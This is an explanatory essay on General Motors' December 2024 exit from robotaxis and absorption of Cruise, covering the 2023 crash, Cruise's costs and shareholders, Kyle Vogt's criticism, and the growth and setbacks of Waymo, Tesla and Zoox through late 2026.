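# General Motors' exit from robotaxis in December 2024 and its absorption of Cruise

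## Cruise before the exit, and what GM announced on December 10, 2024

On December 10, 2024, General Motors (GM), the largest US carmaker, announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development at Cruise, the San Francisco self-driving company it had bought in 2016. A robotaxi is a car in a company-run fleet that carries paying passengers without a human driver. GM said it would combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on cars for private buyers. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and its executives had been saying for over a year that the robotaxis would soon be back on the streets.

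### Robotaxis, driver assistance and the levels of automation

Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a human remains responsible for the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, places driver assistance and robotaxis on the same scale, which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself on any road in any conditions. GM's decision concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

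At Level 2, the system continuously controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, no human driver has to be ready to take over, as long as the car stays within set limits. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes the levels as "you drive" at Level 2, "system drives" but you must be available at Level 3, and "you ride" at Level 4.

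GM developed Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, separately from the company Cruise, despite the similar name. IEEE Spectrum's *Cadillac Adds Level 2 Highway Autonomy With Super Cruise* described the first version as a set of cameras and radar for highway driving, plus a strict monitor that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. GM has sold it since 2017, and St. John and Householder (2026), in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, call it assisted driving and "notably not self-driving". The version that GM plans for 2028, on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, would let the driver look away as well.

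Under SAE's rules, the level depends on the role the designers gave the human, whatever the human actually does. Someone who reads a phone while using Super Cruise is still the driver of a car operating at Level 2, and is neglecting the road. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so a single car can offer Level 3 on a highway and Level 2 elsewhere.

A Cruise robotaxi worked at Level 4, so it drove itself only within set limits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, granted Cruise its first permit for paid rides in *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). The permit covered 30 cars on select streets of San Francisco, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It ruled out driverless rides in heavy rain, fog or smoke, and in hail, sleet or snow. Nobody sat at the wheel during permitted rides, but *In a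 single night* (Mathews, 2024) describes a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where staff watched the fleet around the clock and suggested routes to cars that had got stuck.

### The purchase, the paid service and the $1 billion target

GM's *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to US regulators, lists the price of Cruise at closing on May 12, 2016 as $581 million, with $291 million in cash and about $290 million in new GM stock. Press reports usually put the price at about $1 billion. *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation* (Primack, 2016) traces most of the gap to accounting. GM had also promised payments to key employees if they stayed, and further awards if Cruise reached technical and commercial milestones, but it counted these as employment costs and not as part of the price. Primack's sources, one of whom went back to the deal documents, stood by $1 billion, which is roughly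 what the whole deal could cost GM.

Cruise was a three-year-old company with about 40 engineers when GM acquired it. GM bought all of the shares and later let in outside investors, including Honda and Microsoft. Because of these minority shareholders, GM had to negotiate for part of its own subsidiary in 2024.

Cruise opened its driverless cars to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. The early rides were free, as Choi notes in *Cruise Can Now Charge For Driverless Rides in San Francisco*, and Cruise couldn't charge fares until it received a permit in June, though some accounts date the paid service from February.

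Three months after that permit, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company planned to reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025. RTTNews' *General Motors Driverless Car Service Extended To Phoenix & Austin Cities* (2022) reported that Cruise ran up to 70 driverless cars at a time in San Francisco and meant to double or triple that number by the end of the year. Mathews still counts 70 there at year's end. With 70 cars, $1 billion would be more than $14 million per car, so Cruise would have needed a fleet many times larger, in many more cities, to reach its target.

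It also depended on the Origin, a van-like robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which GM built for Cruise but which was not yet in service. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had spoken of up to $50 billion a year from Cruise by 2030, far more than Vogt had. In *On GM & Cruise*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies self-driving cars in cities, says such projections probably assumed both full-speed expansion and the arrival of the Origin.

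GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, acknowledged at a JP Morgan conference that there was a lot of scepticism about the nearer target, but said that Cruise had "not backed off the billion dollars in 2025", according to EV inFocus. A former Cruise insider told Mathews that the company's internal goal for the end of 2023 was $150 million in annual revenue.

Former employees disagree about whether the cars were ready for this. One told Mathews that they were not, and described cars freezing in the middle of four-way stops. Another recalled billions of miles of simulation and thorough road tests before the 2022 launch, and said that in the early days Cruise would shrink or halt the fleet over even small problems. Both accounts may be true, since much of the worry is about the rush to expand in 2023.

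On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its main rival Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day (CPUC, 2023). Cruise was also expanding into Texas, where it charged an introductory flat fare of $5 for driverless rides, TechCrunch reported.

### The October 2023 crash and the settlements

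On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. A Cruise robotaxi then ran over her and stopped. Its software misread the event as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She arrived at the hospital in critical condition and was later discharged. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by early the next morning but did not mention it in that day's meetings with regulators. They played a video and relied on the officials to notice the dragging themselves, and internet trouble affected all but one of the meetings. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and Vogt resigned.

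Cruise settled with three authorities in 2024, according to GM's annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*). In July it agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 and file reports. In September it accepted a $1.5 million fine from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and two years of closer reporting, with an optional third. In November it reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Attorney in San Francisco. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal agency and paid $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if it kept to a safety compliance programme for three years.

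The fines total about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the cost of running Cruise and less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman. GM was not a party to any of the agreements. When GM gave up on robotaxis in December, the federal investigations were over and Cruise could continue under supervision, so a pending prosecution cannot explain the decision.

### Cruise in late 2024

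After the crash, GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, cut its annual budget by $1 billion and slowed its operations. Steve Kenner, a former Ford safety director, became chief safety officer and could veto each step in returning the cars to the road. In May 2024 he told Mathews that Cruise planned to remap every city, offer commercial rides with a human supervisor in the car, and only then remove the supervisor. GM shelved the Origin in mid-2024. At about the same time, Marc Whitten, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive, became Cruise's chief executive.

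By October the plan was under way, and Cruise was testing in Dallas, Houston and Phoenix with safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel and can take control. It had also resumed some driverless testing in Houston, according to ABC News' *General Motors overcomes US sales drop and China losses*. California still barred its driverless cars.

As late as the end of 2024, Cruise planned to take the drivers out of its cars in Texas and charge fares in the first quarter of 2025, according to *GM’s Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. This would have been a relaunch, since Cruise had sold driverless rides in the state before the shutdown. Cruise had also signed a deal to offer its cars through the ride-hailing app Uber in 2025, which Gizmodo covered with an upbeat statement from Whitten.

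In public, GM was a little more guarded than this. Fortune (2024) reported in October that GM expected Cruise to return to driverless commercial service but had not decided when. Still, outsiders had little reason to expect that the service was about to end. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, recalls more than a year of the same talking points about robotaxis returning soon, and calls the reversal sudden. Earlier in December, Cruise had announced a six-month partnership to help people in Houston get free wheelchair repairs.

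### What GM announced

GM's December 10 statement was narrower than much of the coverage that followed (GM, 2024). GM said it would "no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development work", citing increasing competition and the time and money that growth would take. It planned to combine the Cruise and GM technical teams into a single effort on "autonomous and assisted driving", and expected to spend over $1 billion less a year once the reorganisation was complete.

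GM held about 90% of Cruise and had agreements with other shareholders that would raise its stake above 97%. It would try to buy the rest. GM's plan to restructure Cruise depended on that purchase and on the approval of Cruise's board.

Neither condition looks like much of an obstacle. GM executives held four of the seven board seats when Mathews counted them in May 2024, and GM's existing agreements left it less than 3% of the shares to acquire. As a legal precaution, GM's statement listed failure to acquire all the remaining shares as a risk. At the end of December, GM held about 97% of the shares, and the board's approval was still pending.

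On the call with analysts that afternoon, Jacobson said he expected GM to buy the remaining Cruise shares by early 2025, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. According to GM's statement, the restructuring would end in the first half of 2025. A spokesman told Axios that it would end in mid-2025 and that the work with Cruise's leaders would start after the share purchase (*GM shutters Cruise robotaxi project*, 2024). Barra said on the call that GM had not yet decided how many of Cruise's roughly 2,300 employees would move to GM, as Mathews reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

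GM said it was closing its driverless taxi business, and it described driver assistance as a step towards "fully autonomous personal vehicles", meaning self-driving cars that their users own. Dave Richardson, its head of software, said that GM remained "fully committed to autonomous driving", and Barra told analysts that GM and Cruise would pursue Levels 3 and 4 together. Some of the first reports nevertheless suggested that GM was giving up on self-driving cars altogether. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, an Associated Press story, said that GM would stop funding the whole "autonomous vehicle unit" and turn to partially automated systems such as Super Cruise.

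Cruise had started with Level 4 driving on a few streets at night and tried to widen the area. GM now proposed to start with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that already worked on more than 530,000 miles of road in the US and Canada, and raise its level of automation. Richardson said Super Cruise would expand "to L3 and beyond". GM gave no date in its statement for a Level 3 or Level 4 car, whereas the Texas robotaxis had been due within about three months.

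## GM's case for leaving: cost, competition and a different route to self-driving

GM normally sells a car to a dealer and gets its money straight away. A robotaxi operator has to pay for its cars, keep them on the books and wait for fares. It also needs a lot of staff to test the cars, deal with damage and assist remotely. This difference was behind much of what Barra told analysts on December 10, 2024. She said running a fleet was expensive and "not our core business", according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). She argued that merging Cruise's work with GM's own would be more efficient, given how much time and money Cruise would need to grow in an increasingly competitive market.

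Jacobson, the finance chief, said that GM had spent the past year reviewing its self-driving strategy and had talked to potential investors. He thought none of the options served GM and its shareholders, mainly because a robotaxi business would need significantly more time and capital on top of the $10 billion GM had already put in, S&P Global reported. According to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*, GM found some interest from investors but decided that the business would still cost more than management wanted to spend.

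Richardson, the head of software, argued for a single strategy of adding autonomy to GM's own cars step by step, without a robotaxi business. GM can sell each step, including a driver-assistance system that only works on highways. A robotaxi costs more than an ordinary taxi and has no advantage over one until it can operate without a human driver. Buyers of GM's cars also pay for the hardware, and the company sold about 2.7 million vehicles in the US in 2024.

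On December 11, Barra told reporters in Detroit that GM's own vehicles could also collect the data it needed to develop Cruise's technology further, according to an Automotive News report quoted in Jalopnik's *GM Still Wants To Crack Autonomy* (2024). GM said Super Cruise was logging more than 10 million miles a month, and Barra said Cruise had logged more than 5 million driverless miles in its whole history. These miles are not equivalent, because a Super Cruise driver can step in and Cruise's driverless cars mostly drove on city streets. But highway miles are more useful if GM's next product is eyes-off highway driving.

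The weak point of Richardson's plan is the step beyond Super Cruise, which Mathews notes sharply increases cost and risk. GM had already been too optimistic about that step once. In 2022 Barra set a goal of selling a personal autonomous vehicle by the mid-2020s, but in December 2024 she declined to give a date.

### What Cruise was costing

GM's main measure of profit is EBIT-adjusted, which is profit before interest and tax, excluding items GM treats as exceptional. Cruise always made a loss by this measure. The table gives the figures from GM's 2024 annual report in billions of dollars and adds back the excluded items.

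| Year | EBIT-adjusted loss | Items left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.89 | 1.06 | 2.95 |
| 2023 | 2.70 | 0.48 | 3.17 |
| 2024 | 1.70 | 1.11 | 2.81 |
| Three years | 6.29 | 2.64 | 8.93 |

The item left out in 2022 was a change to employees' stock awards, which made 31 million of them vest at once. In 2023 it was the cost of shutting down operations after the crash, and in 2024 it was mostly the cost of shelving the Origin and of the exit itself. These were all costs of trying to build a robotaxi business, so $8.9 billion is the better measure of what the attempt cost GM over three years. The smaller figures, which exclude these items, better indicate what GM could save each year by stopping.

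GM made an EBIT-adjusted profit of $14.9 billion in 2024, after subtracting Cruise's loss. Without Cruise, it would have made about $16.6 billion, so the loss was roughly a tenth of the profit from GM's other businesses.

News reports give very different figures for Cruise's yearly cost. Most of them are correct, but they measure different things:

- **$1.3 billion** is Mathews' figure for "this year". It matches the EBIT-adjusted loss for the nine months to September 2024, which the stock-market note *General Motors makes a U-turn on Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts at $1.28 billion, so it probably leaves out the last quarter.
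- **$1.7 billion** is the same measure for the full year.
- **About $2 billion**, the figure that GM used in December, is spending before subtracting Cruise's revenue. General Motors' *Segment Reporting* puts it at $1.958 billion, without the exceptional items.
- **$2.2 billion** is the cash that Cruise's operations used up, according to General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025).
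- **$3.0 billion** is Cruise's operating loss in the same results, which includes the exceptional charges. It also includes the part of the loss that fell on outside shareholders, which EBIT-adjusted leaves out.

Cruise had revenue of $257 million in 2024, although it carried no paying passengers that year. Nearly all of it seems to have come from GM. When GM combined its divisions' results, it subtracted $256 million of sales between them on the same line of the accounts.

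### What GM would save, and what it cost to leave

GM promised to cut more than $1 billion a year from the roughly $2 billion it was spending on Cruise. It therefore expected to keep spending several hundred million dollars a year, perhaps close to a billion, on Cruise's engineers and technology. In January 2025, Jacobson told analysts that GM would save only about $500 million that year because it did not expect to finish absorbing Cruise's staff until mid-2025 (transcript in Bakst, 2025, *GM CEO Mary Barra*).

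Cruise recorded $522 million in charges for the exit in December 2024. About $173 million of that was non-cash, a write-down of things Cruise had already paid for. The remaining $349 million or so would be paid in cash. On GM's forecast, the savings from the exit would cover these charges within the first year. This excludes earlier write-offs, such as the $631 million for the Origin, because GM could not have recovered that money by continuing.

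The exit also made some of GM's published figures look worse. GM had excluded Cruise's cash use from "adjusted automotive free cash flow", its preferred measure of the cash its car business produces. Once Cruise's engineers moved into the North American business, their cost would count toward it. Jacobson expected them to reduce that division's 2025 profit margin by about half a percentage point, or nearly $800 million based on its 2024 revenue.

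### The minority shareholders

In March 2022, GM bought out SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large investor in Cruise, for $2.1 billion and put another $1.35 billion into Cruise in SoftBank's place. In December 2024, it acquired preferred shares from several investors, and common shares from another, for what it called "an insignificant amount".

The minority shareholders had little to bargain with, which may explain why they accepted. At the end of 2024 Cruise had $308 million in cash, down from $1.3 billion a year earlier, and its debts exceeded its assets by about $900 million. It owed some $2.4 billion in long-term debt, nearly all of it to GM. Lenders are repaid before shareholders when a company fails, so GM's claims came ahead of theirs. GM had also just announced that it would stop funding Cruise.

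The buyout added about $1.2 billion to the 2024 earnings credited to GM's common shareholders, raising them from $6.0 billion to $7.2 billion, although it brought in no cash and did not change net income. Preferred shares are recorded in a company's accounts at a set value, and if the company buys them back for less, accounting rules treat the difference as a gain for common shareholders. That gain accounted for about a dollar of the $6.37 that GM reported per share. The SoftBank deal had reduced earnings credited to common shareholders by $909 million in 2022.

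Microsoft, which had joined a $2 billion funding round for Cruise in January 2021, said it would take a charge of about $800 million, or 9 cents a share, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. GeekWire noted that the disclosure came at the bottom of a filing about the votes at Microsoft's annual meeting. The loss was small for a company of Microsoft's size, but it gives some idea of how much outside investors still thought Cruise was worth.

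Honda lost a planned business as well as an investment. On October 19, 2023, less than a week before California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, Honda (2023) announced that it, GM and Cruise planned to form a joint company and start a driverless taxi service in Japan in early 2026. The service was to use the Origin, so by the summer of 2024 it no longer had a vehicle. After GM's announcement, Honda confirmed that it was leaving the robotaxi partnership and would sell its Cruise shares to GM, according to Just Auto.

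### The competition in December 2024

Several big companies had already given up developing robotaxis when Barra called the market "increasingly competitive". Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. In October 2022, Ford began winding down Argo AI, which Volkswagen had also funded. Mathews counted Waymo as Cruise's only major competitor.

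But Waymo was extending its lead. It was running robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and preparing to start in Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It had opened the Los Angeles service to everyone in November. In October it had closed a $5.6 billion funding round led by Alphabet, while GM's last big payment to Cruise, in June, was $850 million.

The other rivals were mainly a future threat. Tesla had started limited testing in San Francisco and planned to launch a robotaxi business in 2026. Amazon owned another developer, Zoox, and several Chinese companies, including Baidu, were also developing robotaxis. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was close to President-elect Donald Trump, whose administration was likely to loosen the rules on driverless cars. Looser rules would have helped Cruise too, so they aren't a clear argument for or against GM's decision.

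Waymo was still losing billions of dollars a year (Eckert and Shepardson, 2024). GM could take this as a sign both that nobody had yet shown robotaxis could make money and that Cruise's main rival could bear losses that GM could not. Alphabet, Waymo's owner, earned more than $100 billion a year, against $14 billion to $15 billion for GM, and analysts at Barclays concluded that a robotaxi business is best off with a wealthy owner. Their argument seems to deserve more weight than the number of competitors.

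### How investors and analysts reacted

GM's shares rose about 3% after hours on December 10 but were down about 1% late the next day. *General Motors makes a U-turn on Cruise robotaxi business* attributes the rise to the savings and the fall to the loss of a business that GM had once expected to bring in $50 billion a year. That is plausible, but a 1% daily fall is ordinary for a carmaker's shares, so it doesn't show how investors judged the decision.

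Most Wall Street analysts agreed that GM needed to get out, Eckert and Shepardson reported. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research called the exit a step in the right direction, because investors were losing patience with around $10 billion of spending that had produced so little. But he also called it "a black eye" for the credibility of GM's managers, who had been promoting the $50 billion figure only a year before.

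Reilly Brennan, whose firm Trucks Venture Capital invests in self-driving companies, thought GM had picked the wrong moment. He said in a Bloomberg feature, reprinted by SupplyChainBrain, that GM might have unlocked billions of dollars in value if it could have waited until Waymo went public. Presumably a public price for Waymo would have made Cruise easier to value and sell. But GM would have had to keep funding Cruise until then, with no date for a Waymo listing.

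### Whether cost and competition explain the decision

GM's announcement did not mention the October 2023 crash. According to a reporter's account, Barra said the next day that the crash had forced a pause while Cruise repaired its relations with regulators. She said that the $50 billion target had been based on detailed plans, and that slower progress on the technology and Cruise's own troubles had delayed them.

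The crash hurt Cruise's competitive position more than it raised its costs. Cruise had already lost almost $1.9 billion before exceptional items in 2022, when its cars were on the road and its managers were planning to expand. Before the crash, it had been a real rival to Waymo in San Francisco. It then spent a year getting back to supervised testing while Waymo added passengers and cities, so by December 2024 GM would have been paying to catch up.

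GM probably left when it did because Cruise was running out of money. The $850 million from June would last only into the first quarter of 2025. According to the Bloomberg feature, senior managers decided that the cost and time outweighed the benefits as the driverless restart, planned for Houston at the end of December, approached. GM had to either make a large new commitment or leave, and leaving after the relaunch would have been more embarrassing and more expensive.

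GM appears to have been able to afford Cruise. In November 2023, a month after the crash, its board approved a $10 billion share buyback. GM bought back another $7.1 billion of shares in 2024, more than three times what it spent on Cruise that year, and in June the board authorized a further $6 billion. Buybacks reward the remaining shareholders by giving each share a larger stake in the company. GM's car business produced $14.0 billion of adjusted free cash flow in 2024, enough to cover the $2.2 billion that Cruise used as well as the buybacks and dividends.

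GM had other demands on its cash. It planned to invest $10 billion to $11 billion in 2025, including in battery plants, and its electric cars were not yet profitable after all their costs were counted. GM expected its joint venture in China to pay for its own restructuring, so China required less of GM's cash than the headlines implied. These demands did not force GM to close Cruise, and its executives did not really claim they did. They said the exit fitted GM's "capital allocation priorities", which in practice meant they preferred to spend the money on GM's existing business and its shareholders.

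That preference was reasonable if the returns from robotaxis were distant enough. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet and brought in revenue, but that profits were "way out there with a lot of uncertainty". The relevant cost is also that of a growing Cruise, which would have been well above the $2 billion it spent while barely operating. A single funding round like Waymo's would have used up most of a year's buyback money. GM gave no estimate in its announcement of how much Cruise would have needed or when it might have turned a profit, so nobody outside the company can check the central claim in its case.

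## Kyle Vogt's criticism of GM, and how the robotaxi business has developed since

Kyle Vogt had left Cruise eight months before GM shelved the Origin. On July 23, 2024, he wrote on X that GM repeatedly gets "a five to 10-year head start, but then fumbles the ball" (Hogan, 2024, *GM 'Repeatedly Fumbles The Ball' On New Technology, Ex-Cruise CEO Says*). His example was the EV1, an electric car that GM offered in the 1990s and then withdrew. In December, after GM announced its exit from robotaxis, he called the company "a bunch of dummies."

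The December post is only an insult, but the argument in the July post applies even better to the exit than to the Origin. Cruise was one of very few companies that had carried paying passengers without a driver. Getting there had taken years and more than $10 billion, and GM gave up a few months before the planned relaunch in Texas. On this view, GM paid most of the cost of entering the business and left before the returns. But GM could not recover the $10 billion by staying, so Vogt's case depends on the remaining cost having been small compared with what Cruise could still have earned.

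Vogt now runs The Bot Company, which is developing a robot for household chores, and has talked about Cruise in later interviews. The show notes for No Priors' *Building Hard Tech in Hard Markets* list segments on scaling self-driving cars and on lessons from Cruise. The full title of Cheeky Pint's *The Bot Company founder and CEO Kyle Vogt on home robots* includes "why he'll never sell another company". If GM is the reason, his complaint also covers the 2016 sale of Cruise to GM.

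### GM's record with early technology

Hogan thought Vogt had a point, and said one of the most persistent criticisms of GM is that it gets ahead, drops the product and then scrambles to catch up. Some of the examples support this criticism better than others.

The EV1 is the clearest case of GM abandoning a lead. GM had a modern electric car on the road years before Tesla existed, yet it was as unprepared for Tesla's rise as everyone else. But Tesla, founded in 2003, did not make a full-year profit until 2020. If GM had kept making the EV1, it might have lost money for two decades before the market developed.

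The Volt, a plug-in hybrid, supports Vogt's criticism better, because GM would not have had to wait as long for demand to grow. GM stopped making it in 2019, before plug-in hybrids caught on, and by mid-2024 was rushing to bring plug-in hybrids back by 2027. Hogan also cites the hybrid trucks and SUVs that GM was selling in 2009 and dropped before Ford and Toyota succeeded in that market.

GM cancelled the Bolt, a small electric car, and then decided to relaunch it when buyers wanted cheaper electric models. The interruption was costly, but GM did not leave the market for good.

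GM never shut Super Cruise down, but it lost its lead by moving too slowly. Hogan thinks Super Cruise was the best mainstream system of its kind when it came out in 2017. GM at first sold it only on the Cadillac CT6, which he calls "a total dud", and by the time it reached GM's popular models, Ford had a rival system. Super Cruise is now the basis of GM's self-driving plans.

GM has a record of starting early and failing to follow through. The list is biased, though, because critics tend to remember the dropped projects that later succeeded for someone else and not the ones that turned out to be worthless. Even the good examples show only that a market eventually appeared, not that GM would have made money by waiting for it.

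### The case against Vogt

Cruise also fits the pattern less well than the EV1 did. Cruise was well ahead of other carmakers, but it had fallen behind Waymo by December 2024, so it had already lost much of the lead that Vogt accused GM of throwing away.

At the end of 2022, Vogt announced "the golden years of AV expansion", according to WPR's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year*. The crash that grounded Cruise's fleet came ten months later. Experts who spoke to Automotive News put much of the blame for Cruise's troubles on Vogt's focus on growing fast, Hogan reported. A report on how Cruise handled the crash listed "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment" among the causes of its failings, and Cruise accepted the report's conclusions, according to Fortune (2024).

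Vogt therefore has a personal interest in arguing that GM abandoned a good company, because the alternative explanation is that he damaged it. This is a reason to check his claims, but he may still be right about GM.

Richard Bishop told Mathews that even a large Cruise fleet would have been far from a profit. That objection does not depend on Vogt's motives. Bishop could agree completely with Vogt about the technology and still disagree about whether GM should have paid for it. Two more years of other companies' results now give some evidence on that question.

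### Waymo's growth and losses

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before. By February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By late October it operated in 15 US cities, with 15 more "up next". Its fleet has about 4,500 cars.

California publishes more detailed figures. Hubbard (2026) used them in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to calculate that Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than in September 2025, but the weekly average was only 8% above the weekly peak in April, and the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second.

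Waymo's cars also drove 18% more miles in that quarter, even though they provided fewer rides. Nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas. Empty miles bring in no fares but still need staff. Waymo's remote team had to help a stopped car about five times per 1,000 miles in both quarters.

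Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October. Including a $5.6 billion round in October 2024, it has raised $26.6 billion in two years, more than twice what GM spent on Cruise over eight years.

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss. It reports Waymo within its Other Bets division, which had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Some of that loss belongs to other businesses, but the division lost about as much in three months as GM was spending on Cruise in a year. The loss equaled about 5% of Alphabet's operating income for the quarter, whereas Cruise, when it was barely operating, cost GM roughly a tenth of the profit from its other businesses.

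Waymo's figures also make Vogt's target of $1 billion in revenue by 2025 look very optimistic. To take in that much from its 15 million rides that year, Waymo would have had to average about $67 a ride.

### California's freeway ban and the recalls

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day everywhere it offered them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The suspension covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still offers rides on city streets and tests cars on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, so several outlets' reports that month that it had left US highways are true only of its passenger service.

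Two incidents prompted the ban. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because of the danger to construction workers.

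Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem and reported more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company began returning to freeways at the end of July. The DMV concluded that the earlier fixes had not worked, and it has given no date for lifting the ban.

Waymo then filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19. Such recalls call for a fix, usually to the software, and do not take the cars out of service. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered 11 times between October 1 and November 9, without any collisions or injuries. Waymo has no permanent fix yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways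 for now.

The second concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6, before it filed the recall.

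NHTSA is also investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update that should have prevented it. NHTSA and federal accident investigators are looking into a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The California data also suggest improvement, with 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures. A low crash rate doesn't rule out a persistent problem with construction zones, since a car can enter them many times before it hits anyone.

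Waymo will probably lose some business because of the ban. In July and August, when its cars were mostly off the freeways, its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week, about 13% below the April peak. The freeway pause may not explain all of that drop.

### Tesla, Zoox and Uber

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is carrying riders in Austin and Dallas. Tesla put dozens on the road in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026), and added Dallas in November. It also runs Model Y robotaxis in both cities and in six others in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still have a human supervisor because of California's rules.

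Elon Musk talks of two million Cybercabs in the US, but Kothari is sceptical because Tesla has a history of missing its targets. The service is still small. When the Cybercab launched, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about a million miles without supervision, and Waymo was about 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

Amazon's Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began carrying people from a waiting list in San Francisco that November. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals either, so two companies have now put riders in the kind of car that GM shelved with the Origin. GM said at the time that Cruise could keep developing its software on the Bolt, without the cost and regulatory trouble of a special vehicle. Hogan found that reasonable in 2024, but warned that GM could fall behind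 if competitors were willing to accept that cost and trouble.

Uber sold its own self-driving unit but has returned to the business as a partner. In August 2026, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars over the coming years (Yildirim, 2026, *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'*). Self-driving cars were then available on Uber in seven cities, and he expected as many as 15 by the end of the year.

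### Whether more money would have made Cruise viable

Waymo has proved Vogt partly right by showing that large numbers of people will pay to ride in driverless cars, and that one company can run thousands of them in many cities. Barra's warning about competition has also held up, since Waymo and Tesla both now offer rides in Dallas, where Cruise was testing in late 2024. Bishop's doubt about profit remains. Waymo has the most cars, riders and experience, but it is still borrowing to expand, and the division it belongs to loses $5.50 for every dollar of revenue.

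GM might not have needed a profit, however, if it could have sold Cruise. At a tenth of Waymo's 2026 valuation, Cruise would have been worth $12.6 billion, more than GM had spent on it. This is the best argument for waiting, and it is close to the one Reilly Brennan made when GM left. But investors valued Waymo as the market leader, and GM had found only some interest in Cruise in 2024.

Cruise would also have been in a much weaker position than Waymo with regulators. The DMV responded to Waymo's repeated mistakes by barring it from freeways, but still allowed it on city streets. After the 2023 crash, a paper from the California State Assembly notes, the DMV took away Cruise's permits both to deploy driverless cars and to test them. Cruise's case was more serious because of the injury and the accusation of misrepresentation, so the difference doesn't prove that the agency favours Waymo. But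 it suggests that Cruise had little room for another mistake. Cruise was also still bound by its agreement with federal prosecutors.

Tesla's service suggests that Cruise could have operated without California for a while. Texas and Florida have fewer regulatory obstacles, and Cruise would have relaunched there well before the Cybercab. With Uber supplying customers, as the two companies had planned, and perhaps some capital, a smaller Cruise in Texas looks more plausible now than it did in December 2024. GM would still have had to fund it until it made money or found a buyer, and we can't tell from Waymo's results how many years that would have taken.

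## What became of Cruise's staff and technology inside GM

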